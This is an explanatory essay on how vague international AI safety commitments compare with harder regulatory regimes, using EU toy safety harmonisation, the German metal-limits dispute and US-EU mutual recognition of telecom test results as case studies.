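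Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reports that the practical implications beneath the headings of the Dumfries House Principles on AI include a right to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions, in areas such as health and justice. It also notes that no body checks whether companies comply. This was deliberate, as the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) gives the aim as "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation", as quoted in The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

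It is unclear who has promised anything. LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, whereas the Ditchley Foundation lists participants who contributed. The King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the drafting. The talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone proposed stronger wording or who objected to it.

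A sixth text shows how a demand can weaken when developers sign alongside governments. Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in November. The declaration drops the word "mandatory", which appeared in September's text. Developers instead agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, a company that considers its existing practices sufficient has promised nothing new.

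Other parts of the declaration are firmer. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with independent third-party evaluation, and developers promise to build in ways of shutting a model down, even during training. The compliance commitment applies only where such standards exist. The comparison with September is also imperfect, because only five countries had signed both texts and the United Kingdom, France and Japan had joined. Still, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon contributed to the Dumfries principles and are absent from the Paris list. This is consistent with weaker wording attracting more supporters, though the companies may have had other reasons for their absence.

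### Why a certified company can have an uncertified model

ISO/IEC 42001 differs from the other texts because an outsider can audit compliance with it. An organization that adopts the standard must define how it assesses AI risks and repeat the assessment at planned intervals or when something significant changes. A certifier then checks whether it does so, and a company that loses its certificate can lose customers.

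The certifier checks whether the organization follows a sound process for managing risk, not whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon. The standard lets the organization decide how much risk to accept, because the same standard has to work for a hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a company that trains frontier models.

Suppose a weaver sets a target of 150 degrees, tests every roll, records each failure and corrects the cause. Its management system could pass an audit with no faults, but its cloth would still be illegal in both A and B. Certifying the cloth requires holding a flame to a sample and comparing the result with a limit. Under the general ISO rules for management-system certifiers, a certified company therefore may not imply on its packaging that the product is certified.

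The certificate is still useful because an auditor can find out whether a developer keeps records and has someone responsible for testing. A developer with neither is unlikely to notice a dangerous capability. But a certificate covers only the activities the company chose to include, so a buyer needs to read its scope. A government that accepted it in place of a model evaluation would be replacing a requirement about the model with one about how the developer is managed.

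### Matching headings

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of two frameworks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that sorts an organization's work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. One matches the guide with ISO/IEC 42001. NIST completed another with Singapore's media and technology regulator in 2023, which matches the guide with AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework and software toolkit.

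Crosswalks save companies work by showing where a risk assessment documented for one framework also satisfies the other. This reduces the first of the OECD's three costs, finding out what each authority wants. Crosswalks also help officials spot subjects that one framework covers and the other leaves out.

Crosswalks between frameworks compare the topics each one covers. A crosswalk between the textile laws of countries A and B would have a row for fire resistance with an entry for each country, and the row would look the same whether B's limit was 180 degrees or 80. To show that the two laws were equally strict, the crosswalk would also need to compare the limits, the test methods, who assesses the product and what happens if it fails.

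NIST's guide expressly does not prescribe how much risk an organization should accept. Singapore's AI Verify checks a system against its developer's claims and sets no ethical standard for it to pass. A perfect match between the two would therefore show that both call for measurement but neither sets a required result. Partial matches can also mislead when people chain them together. If half of one provision overlaps with a second, and half of the second overlaps with a third, the first and third may have nothing in common.

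A crosswalk between two frameworks does little harm as a guide for a compliance department. The risk grows when a regulator accepts compliance with one framework as proof of compliance with the other because their headings match. The regulator has then granted equivalence without comparing the requirements.

### Whether companies kept their promises

In one of the Seoul commitments that outsiders could easily check, each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in its 2025 review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, out of the 20 that had made the commitment (16 at Seoul and four later). Some of the policies were thin. For example, TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that the framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was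 a draft that covered only future models not yet in development.

For a voluntary pledge with no penalty, 60 percent is not negligible, and some of these companies might never have written a framework without a deadline. The content of the frameworks was weaker. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 52 percent. The criteria go well beyond what the companies had promised, so a company could score low without breaking its pledge, and the low scores mostly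 reflect how little the pledge required.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to prove a breach. Google released the model in March 2025 and published a first safety document about three weeks later. That August, *TIME* reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments do call for public transparency, but they set no deadline and make an exception for sensitive commercial information. The complaint was reasonable, but the agreed wording was not specific enough to settle it, and there was no judge to rule on it.

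In February 2025, the OECD launched a reporting questionnaire on how companies apply the Hiroshima code. Twenty organizations answered in the first round, from frontier developers such as OpenAI and Google to telecom companies. One question is how the organization defines "unreasonable risks", a term the code leaves open. Comparing the answers shows how far companies' interpretations differ, which was hard to see before.

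In its analysis of that round, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), the OECD found that large technology companies tended to manage risk more systematically than smaller organizations, and that only a few organizations, mostly large ones, used tools such as watermarks to mark AI-generated content. The answers are companies' descriptions of themselves, and those with the least to show did not have to answer. Readers can learn from the reports what developers say they do, but not whether the code changed their practices.

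Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that countries often comply with agreements because the agreements require little more than the countries were already doing. Full compliance with a vague AI pledge could likewise mean that the pledge required little change.

### When a vague agreement hardens

Defenders of vague agreements reply that such texts are a first step. Their strongest example is the Vienna Convention, which some twenty countries signed in March 1985. It obliged them to take "appropriate measures" against human activities likely to harm the ozone layer, but it did not limit any chemicals. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, explains in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the talks had deadlocked over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States and its allies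 wanted to ban most aerosol uses, which the Americans had already done at home. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which it already had.

Two and a half years later, the Montreal Protocol froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels and scheduled cuts to halve it by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Every country eventually joined.

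British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica two months after the Vienna Convention was signed. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, which made staying out costly, and it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Expert panels had to review the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority could then tighten the cuts for everyone, so no single party could veto them.

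The Vienna Convention was vague, but it was a binding treaty with regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols. The conference that adopted it also called for negotiations on a CFC protocol, with 1987 as the target. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the convention was low on precision and high on obligation, while the AI texts are low on both. The Paris Declaration commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but it sets no date for any of these.

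CFCs were also easier to regulate than AI models. Officials could measure them in tonnes, so a promise to halve consumption meant the same thing everywhere. There is no agreed unit for measuring the danger of frontier AI, and a developer cannot replace a risky model with a harmless one that does the same job. Climate agreements tightened much less than those on CFCs. Cutting emissions cost more, and substitutes took longer to arrive. The 1992 climate convention aimed to prevent "dangerous" human interference without defining it, and when countries agreed on a temperature goal in Paris 23 years later, each still chose its own emissions target.

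There are some signs that AI commitments are becoming firmer. In the United States, according to LaCasse, a White House task force has set deadlines for a September 2026 agreement with leading developers. It expects safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by the end of December, and independent compliance committees a month later. The deadlines add precision, but nobody has said what happens to a company that misses one. Britain is moving more slowly through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work with industry on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", and says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements.

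The clearest case so far is the safety framework that companies promised at Seoul. California's law now requires large developers to publish one, and signatories of the EU code of practice must write one too. Legislators in individual jurisdictions made the promise enforceable without needing the consent of the most reluctant government.

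## Product safety: one European rulebook with details left to standards bodies

Under European law, toys "shall not present a risk to the safety or health of users", a requirement hardly more precise than the promises in recent AI declarations. But a company selling a painted wooden train in the EU must meet exact limits on small parts and lead in the paint. Lawmakers set some of these limits, and private standards bodies set the rest. The EU has regulated toys, machines and many other products this way since the 1980s, and its AI Act uses the same method.

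### A French liqueur in Germany

In the 1970s, German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 percent alcohol. German authorities therefore refused to let a retailer import Cassis de Dijon, a weaker French blackcurrant liqueur. Germany defended the rule partly on health grounds, arguing that weak drinks make it easier for people to get used to alcohol. In 1979 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the minimum was an unlawful barrier to trade. Countries had to admit goods lawfully made and sold in another member state unless they had a pressing reason not to, such as public health or consumer protection.

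Pelkmans (2012) explains in *Mutual Recognition* how this became a test of equivalence. If two countries' rules protect people about equally well, the importing country cannot insist on its own. To use the health exception, a country must treat foreign and domestic goods alike, base its rule on a proper risk assessment, and restrict trade no more than necessary.

Under Cassis, the country with the stricter rule must therefore justify it. It can still keep the rule even when the science is unsettled. The court let the Netherlands keep restricting nisin, a preservative, in cheese after scientists gave conflicting testimony about its risks.

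Governments must also send the Commission drafts of new product rules, and objections can suspend a draft for up to 18 months. Between 1999 and 2005 they sent almost 600 drafts a year, and the replies suggest that about 2,100 of the drafts from that period might have obstructed trade. Pelkmans credits this system with saving the single market from fragmentation. It also slows governments that want stricter rules, with an exception for urgent health measures.

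### Why the law leaves out the details

Where national rules were not equivalent, the EU needed a common one. It first tried to settle every technical detail in legislation, and because each country had a veto, negotiations took years. This approach produced 23 directives on tractors alone. Pelkmans argues that the vetoes also made the rules worse, since governments could force unnecessary or costly requirements into them.

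In 1985 the member states agreed on a New Approach, under which legislation would set only the essential requirements, such as what a product must protect people from. European standards bodies would write the technical specifications. One directive on machinery could then cover more than 40,000 types of machine. Toys were among the first products to get such a directive, in 1988.

The New Approach made agreement easier by having technical committees settle the details instead of governments. This left the requirements less vague than those in the AI texts, but the committees' choices could make a rule stricter or laxer than lawmakers intended.

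### One toy on its way to the shop

Suppose a company wants to sell a painted wooden train for two-year-olds. By law, no part may be small enough for a child to swallow or inhale, and the paint may release only a limited amount of lead. The company also has a general duty to ensure the train does not present a risk to children, which covers hazards the law doesn't list.

The company then turns to EN 71, a series of toy standards from the European standards body CEN. These specify the size of the cylinder that a loose wheel must not fit into and how to measure the metal released from the paint in an acid resembling stomach fluid. If the Commission has officially cited the standard, a train that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. This spares companies much argument with inspectors, but they can easily fail to check for hazards the standard omits.

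The standard also affects who checks the train. If cited standards cover every relevant requirement and the company has followed them all, it may do the assessment itself. Otherwise, it must have a notified body examine a sample. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the newest toy law, keeps this arrangement. A new standard can therefore make a requirement more precise while removing the need for an independent check.

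Next the company puts the CE mark on the train. The mark is the company's own declaration that the toy complies, though shoppers may take it for an official approval. The first government official to look at the train may be a market surveillance inspector who finds it in a shop. Inspectors can remove a dangerous toy even if it meets every specific limit, so they can correct for a weak standard. How often they do so depends on each country's budget for inspectors and laboratories.

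The old limits on metals in toys show how much a standards committee can change. The 1988 directive limited a child's exposure from toys to 0.1 micrograms of absorbable arsenic a day. Laboratories cannot measure a child's daily absorption from a toy, so the standard EN 71-3 converted the limit into milligrams of metal released per kilogram of toy material. It assumed that a child swallows 8 milligrams of material a day, which gives an arsenic limit of 12.5 milligrams per kilogram.

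But the standard allowed 25 for arsenic. It also allowed 60 for antimony, where the same calculation gives 25. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 March 2012* (2012) says these limits were raised to make testing feasible. So a toy could legally release twice as much arsenic as the directive implied because of what laboratories could measure at the time. For barium, the standard was stricter than the calculation, with a limit of 1,000 instead of 3,125.

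### What pushes European rules upward

Article 114 of the EU treaty, the legal basis for most common product rules, requires the Commission to start from "a high level of protection" when it proposes rules on health and safety. Parliament and the member states must seek the same. The article doesn't define "high" or require anyone to adopt the strictest national rule, but it makes a proposal to choose the laxest one hard to defend.

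The article also lets a country keep an existing stricter rule, provided it notifies the Commission and can justify the rule on grounds such as health. The Commission has six months to decide, or up to a year in complex cases, and the rule is approved if it misses the deadline. It must reject a rule that is disguised protection for local companies. If it approves one, it must immediately examine whether to change the European rule too, so one country's objection can raise requirements for everybody.

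Introducing a stricter rule after the EU has harmonized is much harder. A country needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace, and a problem specific to its own territory. A new concern about children's health does not qualify by itself, so the country has to ask the Commission to change the common rule.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, by contrast, obliges members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their product regulations. If a regulation pursues a legitimate aim such as safety and follows an international standard, other members must presume that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily. A country that regulates more strictly than the standard loses this presumption and may have to defend its rule.

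The duty has exceptions. Members need not use a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for their aims, for instance because of climate, geography or technological problems. The agreement's preamble also recognizes that each country may protect health at the level it considers appropriate. These exceptions are not automatic. In 2002, Peru successfully challenged an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, although an international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's appeal judges found that the EU had not used the standard as a basis for its rule. But they also held that the complaining country must prove that the standard would achieve the other country's aims, which helps a country that has deliberately chosen a higher level of safety.

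The WTO rule hasn't forced Europe to match the international limits on metals in toys. The international standard, ISO 8124-3, kept the old European limits of 25 mg/kg for arsenic and 90 mg/kg for lead, which the EU replaced in 2009.

### Whether Germany's limits were stricter

Germany voted against the 2009 toy directive because it thought the new metal limits were too loose. In January 2011 it asked the Commission for permission to keep the old limits in German law. Sweden supported the request, while the Czech Republic and Poland objected that it would obstruct trade.

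The rules were difficult to compare because the old standard set one limit for all toy materials and the new directive set three. This table shows the old limits, as converted by EN 71-3, next to those of the 2009 directive, all in milligrams per kilogram. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (2013) lists the converted limits.

| Metal | Old limit, kept by Germany | New: dry or powdery | New: liquid or sticky | New: scraped off |
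|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic | 25 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47 |
| Mercury | 60 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 94 |
| Antimony | 60 | 45 | 11.3 | 560 |
| Lead | 90 | 13.5 | 3.4 | 160 |
| Barium | 1,000 | 4,500 | 1,125 | 56,000 |

Germany pointed to the last column, where every new limit is higher than the old one, and the Commission to the other two, where all the new limits except those for barium are lower. The Commission argued that the 2009 limits also rested on better science. They start from the daily intake that scientists consider tolerable, reserve 5 or 10 percent of it for toys, and account for a child's weight and how much of each material children swallow. Researchers at the Dutch public health institute had put the amounts swallowed at 100 milligrams a day for dry material, 400 for liquid or sticky material, and 8 for scraped-off material.

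Multiplying the arsenic limits by these amounts gives the largest daily dose that a legal toy could release.

| Material | Swallowed per day | Dose at the old limit | Dose at the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry or powdery | 100 mg | 2.5 µg | 0.38 µg |
| Liquid or sticky | 400 mg | 10 µg | 0.36 µg |
| Scraped off | 8 mg | 0.2 µg | 0.38 µg |

The new rule nearly doubled the permitted dose from a painted train but cut the dose from modeling clay or finger paint by more than 80 percent. Germany argued that the three exposures should be added together, since a child may play with several toys in a day. But that total is lower under the new limits, at 1.1 micrograms, than under the old ones, at 12.7.

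Germany had a better case on the text of its law, which allowed only 0.1 micrograms of absorbable arsenic a day. Each of the new limits allows almost four times as much if the body absorbs everything that leaves the toy. In practice, though, the much looser EN 71-3 test had largely replaced the 0.1 limit, because authorities treated any toy that passed the test as meeting the limit, whatever it was made of.

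In March 2012 the Commission rejected Germany's request to keep its own limits for arsenic, antimony and mercury. Germany had conceded that it expected no harm from the new EU limits for antimony and mercury. For lead, the Commission admitted that the EU limits no longer protected children adequately, because the European Food Safety Authority had found in 2010 that there was no safe threshold. It also accepted Germany's case on barium. Yet it approved Germany's limits for both metals only until 21 July 2013 at the latest, one day after the new EU limits took effect.

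Germany sued, and in 2014 the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the Commission's decision on the first three metals. Courthouse News reported that the judges noted that the old limits were laxer for dry and liquid materials, and that children cannot get at scraped-off material as easily. But they annulled the decision on lead. Sanchez-Graells observes in *When time limits result in a prohibition* that the Commission could not present what amounted to a ban as a temporary permission. The court did not need to rule on barium because the Commission had already changed the EU limit.

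Germany appealed and lost in 2015. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court, in line with the General Court, confirms the Commission's ban* (2015) states that a country may judge a risk differently from EU lawmakers, even without new scientific evidence, but must show that its own rule protects health better. Germany had not shown this for these three metals.

The eventual limit for lead was stricter than either side's original position. In 2017 the EU cut its limit for scraped-off material from 160 to 23, about a quarter of the German limit. The cut came seven years after the finding that no level of lead was safe, and for most of that time the Commission itself considered the common rule inadequate.

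### How a German limit became a European one

The same German request covered nitrosamines, chemicals that can form in rubber, some of which probably cause cancer. Since 2008 Germany had allowed rubber toys that children under three put in their mouths to release no more than 0.01 milligrams of them per kilogram. The 2009 directive allowed five times as much, and ten times as much of the substances that turn into nitrosamines.

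EU lawmakers had taken their limits from a study of balloons, which assumed that a child was exposed for five hours a year. Germany replied that children under three put things in their mouths for about three hours a day. The Commission agreed and noted that makers of baby bottle teats already met Germany's stricter limits. It let Germany keep those limits without an expiry date.

This decision is also a small example of the California effect. As far as the Commission knew, no manufacturer had designed separate toys for Germany. Companies met the German limits everywhere, so children in other countries benefited from a rule their own governments had not adopted.

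The European Parliament's *Implementation of the Toy Safety Directive* (2022) notes that the directive was an example of total harmonization. Germany could therefore be stricter only by using the treaty's exception. Parliament asked the Commission to consider adopting the strictest national limit for the whole EU, and the 2025 regulation does this for the toys that Germany's rule covered.

### What the 2025 regulation tightened

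In its largest change, the regulation bans whole classes of chemicals that have no individual limit, as soon as EU chemicals law classifies them as hazardous. These classes include substances that disrupt hormones, damage particular organs or cause breathing allergies. The regulation also bans a list of bisphenols, which manufacturers use in plastics, and the intentional use of PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals. Exemptions cover, for example, inaccessible electronic parts and traces that good manufacturing cannot avoid.

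Some chemical limits that used to apply only to toys for children under three or toys meant for the mouth now cover all toys. Companies must also consider the combined effect of different chemicals. The limits on arsenic, antimony and mercury that Germany had challenged remain at their 2009 levels.

The rules for checking toys change less. Companies can still assess their own toys when they follow the standards in full, but every toy needs a digital passport containing compliance information. Customs computers will block any toy whose passport has no valid registration. This should catch sellers who did no paperwork, but a dishonest seller can still register a dangerous toy, and the regulation states that registration does not prove compliance. Companies have until 1 August 2030 to adapt, according to Bureau Veritas' *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 Published* (2025).

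### What recalls and injuries can measure

National authorities report dangerous products to one another through the Safety Gate system. It recorded 4,671 alerts in 2025, the most since it began in 2003, according to the European Commission (*Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). Toys accounted for 16 percent of them (Mazzantini, 2026), or roughly 750.

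More alerts do not necessarily mean that products are more dangerous. If one toy in ten is unsafe, inspectors who test 2,000 toys instead of 1,000 will find about 200 unsafe ones instead of 100. Agence Europe's *2025, a record year for hazard alerts on products entering EU* (2026) attributes the rise to both better use of the system and a growing number of items. Even the share of tested toys that fail can mislead, because inspectors look for suspicious products. A fair comparison would need random samples of toys, tested by the same method each year.

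The alerts are better evidence about enforcement than about how strict the limits are, and lowering a limit does nothing about sellers who never test for it. *New EU Safety Gate report* (2026), from the trade association Toy Industries of Europe, attributes about 97 percent of toy alerts to "rogue traders" who ignore the law. The association has an interest in this explanation, but it is consistent with the Commission's evaluation of the 2009 directive, which found that many non-compliant and unsafe toys remained on sale. About 80 percent of the EU's toy imports come from China, according to the European Parliament's *Toy safety*, and many unsafe toys reach families through online marketplaces.

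Injury figures would measure safety more directly, but Europe lacks usable ones. The European Parliament complained in its 2022 resolution that there were no consistent EU-wide statistics on toy accidents, making it difficult to measure how well the directive protected children. The United States estimates toy injuries from a sample of hospital emergency rooms. Such figures can help identify choking or burns, but many of the injuries are falls from scooters that met every rule.

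Europe's toy rules have clearly become stricter on paper since 1988, and the toys that careful manufacturers sell probably meet higher standards, but nobody can show from the available data how many children this has protected. Emergency room records, for example, will not capture the effect of a little extra lead on a child's development. In *European Commission TSD Evaluation & Report*, Toy Industries of Europe objects that it has never seen an example of a compliant toy endangering a child's health, but this is weak reassurance about chemicals whose effects appear years later and have several possible sources.

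### Who writes the standards

Critics of the New Approach object that it hands public decisions to the companies that must obey them. Standards committees need people who know how products are made and tested, and most of those people work for manufacturers or laboratories. Taking part also takes time and travel, and a large company can recover the expense through a favorable standard, while a consumer group cannot.

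The limit on bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics, gives this criticism some support. In 2014 the Commission set it at 0.1 milligrams per liter, a figure it took from a voluntary standard that toymakers already applied, according to Food Packaging Forum's *European Commission limits BPA in toys* (2014). The 2025 regulation allows a twentieth of that. But the European Food Safety Authority had meanwhile concluded that bisphenol A was much more harmful than it had thought, so the comparison does not prove that industry had kept the earlier limit loose.

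Other toy standards required more than the law did. The 2009 directive allowed finger paints to release up to 0.05 milligrams of nitrosamines per kilogram, and by 2012 CEN was preparing a stricter limit in its standard. Together with the changes to the arsenic and barium limits, this suggests that committees change the level of protection, but not always in ways that suit manufacturers.

Defenders reply that governments keep control over the result. The Commission requests the standards and decides whether to cite them, and member states or the European Parliament can formally object. EU law also requires standards bodies to encourage consumer, environmental and labor groups to take part, and the EU funds some of these groups. If the standards bodies fail to deliver an adequate standard, the 2025 regulation lets the Commission write its own specifications. These checks work only if someone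 outside the committee has the expertise to notice a weak test.

Pelkmans adds that the standards are voluntary, so an innovative company can meet the legal requirement in another way. A toymaker that does this must pay a notified body for an examination that competitors following the standards avoid, so few small toymakers are likely to choose it.

The EU's courts have gradually come to treat standards less like private documents. In *Fra.bo* (2012), an Italian maker of pipe fittings challenged a private German body that had canceled its certificate. The Court of Justice held that the rules on free movement apply to such a body when national law makes the body's certification practically necessary for selling a product. In *James Elliott* (2016), a case about defective stone in an Irish building, the court ruled that harmonized standards form part of EU law, so it can interpret them.

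Free access to the text of the standards took longer. Standards bodies finance themselves partly by selling standards, so citizens often had to pay to read the details of a safety law. Two nonprofit groups asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, three of them on toys, including the one on nitrosamines. The Commission refused, and in 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the Commission's reasons for refusing.

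The court has been less receptive to complaints about who sits on the committees. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected to an EU law that requires tar and nicotine to be measured by international standards the tobacco industry had helped write. The testing machines leave open the ventilation holes in cigarette filters, which smokers cover with their fingers and lips, so they measure less than a smoker inhales. In 2022 the court held that the industry's participation was not enough to invalidate the law.

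## Telecom equipment: accepting each other's test results

The EU could write one rulebook for toys because its members share a legislature and a court. The United States and the EU don't, and in the 1990s neither wanted to adopt the other's rules for radios and telephones, so they agreed to accept each other's test results. Under the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* that they signed in 1998, each side can keep its own standards, but an American laboratory can test a product against European rules for sale in Europe, and a European laboratory can do the reverse.

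The agreement has a general framework and six annexes. One annex covers telecom equipment, including every radio transmitter that needs official approval. Another covers electromagnetic compatibility, meaning that a device neither interferes with other electronics nor fails when they interfere with it. The other four cover electrical safety, recreational boats, drug manufacturing and medical devices.

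### A doorbell that is legal in only one market

Suppose a Finnish company makes a Wi-Fi doorbell that transmits at half a watt in the 2.4 gigahertz band. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allows Wi-Fi transmitters up to one watt in that band, while European rules allow a tenth of a watt. The two limits apply to power measured at different points, but with an ordinary antenna the doorbell would pass in the US and fail in Europe.

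To sell the doorbell in the United States, the company takes it to a Finnish laboratory that Finland has designated to test against American rules. The laboratory measures the doorbell's power and any stray signals in neighboring bands, and compares them with the FCC's limits. A certification body, which can also be in Europe, reviews the laboratory's report and approves the doorbell for the American market. The FCC must accept this approval without having the doorbell tested again.

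The company still can't sell the half-watt doorbell at home, because the 1998 agreement leaves both limits unchanged. It might be able to if the *Cassis de Dijon* principle applied across the Atlantic.

The FCC also keeps its power to act after a product is sold. Under the agreement's safeguard clause, a regulator that finds a product dangerous or in breach of its rules can immediately recall it or ban its import. The regulator must tell the other side within fifteen days and give its reasons, but it doesn't need permission. The same article preserves each side's right to choose its own level of protection.

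If the FCC lowered its limit to a quarter of a watt, the Finnish laboratory would have to test against the new limit from the day it took effect in the United States. The telecom annex makes this automatic, and the framework normally requires 60 days' notice of such changes. A government can therefore tighten a rule without reopening the agreement.

### Who vouches for the laboratory

Because American consumers now depend on a Finnish laboratory, the agreement makes each government responsible for the assessors on its own territory. Each government designates its assessors using the importing side's criteria, which draw on international guides for laboratories and certifiers, and must audit them regularly. In the United States, the FCC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology do this for telecom equipment.

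The importing side has 60 days to accept or oppose a proposed assessor. It can keep an assessor off the list by presenting documented evidence that the assessor is not competent. Officials from both sides may then check the assessor before anyone proposes it again.

Either side can have an approved assessor suspended without the other's consent. It must first explain its doubts in writing, and the assessor gets a chance to reply. A joint committee for the sector then has ten days to settle the matter, and a higher joint committee has another ten. If neither committee settles it, the side with doubts can have the assessor suspended until both sides agree on what to do. Removing an assessor permanently takes longer and needs the other side's consent. Certificates issued before a suspension generally remain valid, though a regulator can reject them on safety grounds.

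The agreement also does not require the United States to accept test results from laboratories in a third country just because the EU accepts them under a separate agreement.

The telecom annex first required a 24-month trial. Regulators evaluated foreign test reports themselves, but could ask for more information only about gaps, inconsistencies or departures from their rules. They had six weeks to decide on each application. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) report in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, a review for the OECD, that the telecom and electromagnetic compatibility annexes have been fully operational since December 2000.

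### Two phases around the Pacific

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) concluded a telecom arrangement in 1998. It is voluntary and has two phases. In the first, an economy accepts test reports from designated foreign laboratories, but its own certifiers still read them and decide whether to approve the product. In the second, it also accepts certificates from foreign bodies, which make that decision on its behalf. Those bodies apply the importing economy's requirements, as in the transatlantic agreement.

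Members can join the first phase and stay there. This is a sensible way to build trust, because a certifier who reads foreign reports every week will notice implausible measurements before the product goes on sale. In the second phase, the importing regulator would probably discover them only through complaints or its own spot checks.

### From official approval to the maker's own declaration

While Americans and Europeans were still checking each other's paperwork, the EU stopped requiring most of it. Until then, manufacturers of telecom equipment generally needed type approval, in which an outside body examines a sample before sale. A 1999 directive, which took effect in April 2000, let them declare compliance themselves. They must still test the product, keep a technical file for inspectors and sign a declaration. For radio requirements, as for toys, they need a notified body if they don't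 follow the harmonized standards.

Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that the reform made half of the telecom annex largely redundant. American manufacturers no longer needed an American certifier to approve most equipment for Europe, because they could sign the declaration themselves. European manufacturers still needed certification for transmitters sold in the United States.

The FCC also accepts a supplier's declaration, but mainly for equipment that emits radio noise only as a by-product. The table compares the FCC's two categories with the European rules for radio equipment. The FCC categories are shown as they stood in 2017, when the FCC introduced the current form of declaration.

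| | US certification | US supplier's declaration | EU manufacturer's declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical products | Phones, Wi-Fi routers | Computer monitors, printers | Phones, Wi-Fi routers |
| Testing | Accredited laboratory that the FCC recognizes | Any capable laboratory, including the supplier's own | Any capable laboratory, including the manufacturer's own |
| Who approves it before sale | A private certification body | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company, if it follows the cited standards |
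| Public record | Entry in the FCC's database | None | None in most cases |

Europe kept its limits on radio power the same but moved most checking from before the sale to after it. Europe made this change by itself, and it altered checking far more than the mutual recognition agreement had.

European inspectors have since found many products that break the rules. When the European Commission proposed a new radio directive in 2012, it cited national authorities' findings that between 28 and 56 percent of products met the technical requirements and only about 20 percent met the administrative ones, such as declarations and labels. In a 2014 campaign on electromagnetic compatibility, authorities from fourteen countries examined 55 solar panel inverters. About a third stayed within the limits on radio noise, and fewer than one in ten passed both the technical and administrative checks.

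The combined figures exaggerate the danger because they include faults such as a missing address, which doesn't cause radio interference, though it does make the manufacturer harder to find in a recall. The technical failures are more worrying, but the samples, like those for toys, weren't random, and 55 inverters is a very small sample. The figures also don't show that self-declaration caused the failures. That would require a comparison with similar tests from the years of type approval.

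### How Europe added cybersecurity

Europe raised its requirements despite recognition. Its radio laws had long let the Commission add rules on privacy and fraud for particular kinds of equipment. In 2021 the Commission used this power for devices that can connect to the internet. Such devices must not harm networks. Those that handle personal data must protect it, and those that let users transfer money must guard against fraud. The rules have applied since August 2025, a year later than planned because the standards bodies needed more time.

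The Commission cited the new standards in January 2025, with some restrictions where it considered them too weak. For instance, if the doorbell's buyer can choose not to set a password, following the standard does not create a presumption of compliance, and the company still needs an outside check by a notified body.

These rules extended radio regulation to a new kind of harm, 25 years after the transatlantic agreement took effect. American companies must also meet them to sell in Europe. The United States didn't have to adopt the rules or consent to them, so the agreement did not give the less ambitious side a veto.

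### Why the FCC stopped recognizing Chinese laboratories

Chinese laboratories test most devices sold in the United States, although the two countries have no mutual recognition agreement. In 2025, they tested more than 82 percent of the new devices that the FCC's system approved (Neenan, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, 2026). Laboratories in the United States tested about 4 percent (ChinaTechNews.com, *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, 2026). The FCC had recognized the Chinese laboratories on its own initiative.

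RCR Wireless' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices* explains that until 2025 this recognition depended on whether a laboratory could test accurately, not on who owned it. In May 2025 the FCC barred laboratories, certifiers and accreditation bodies that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. Its order (FCC, 2025) defines these entities using existing government lists of security threats, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

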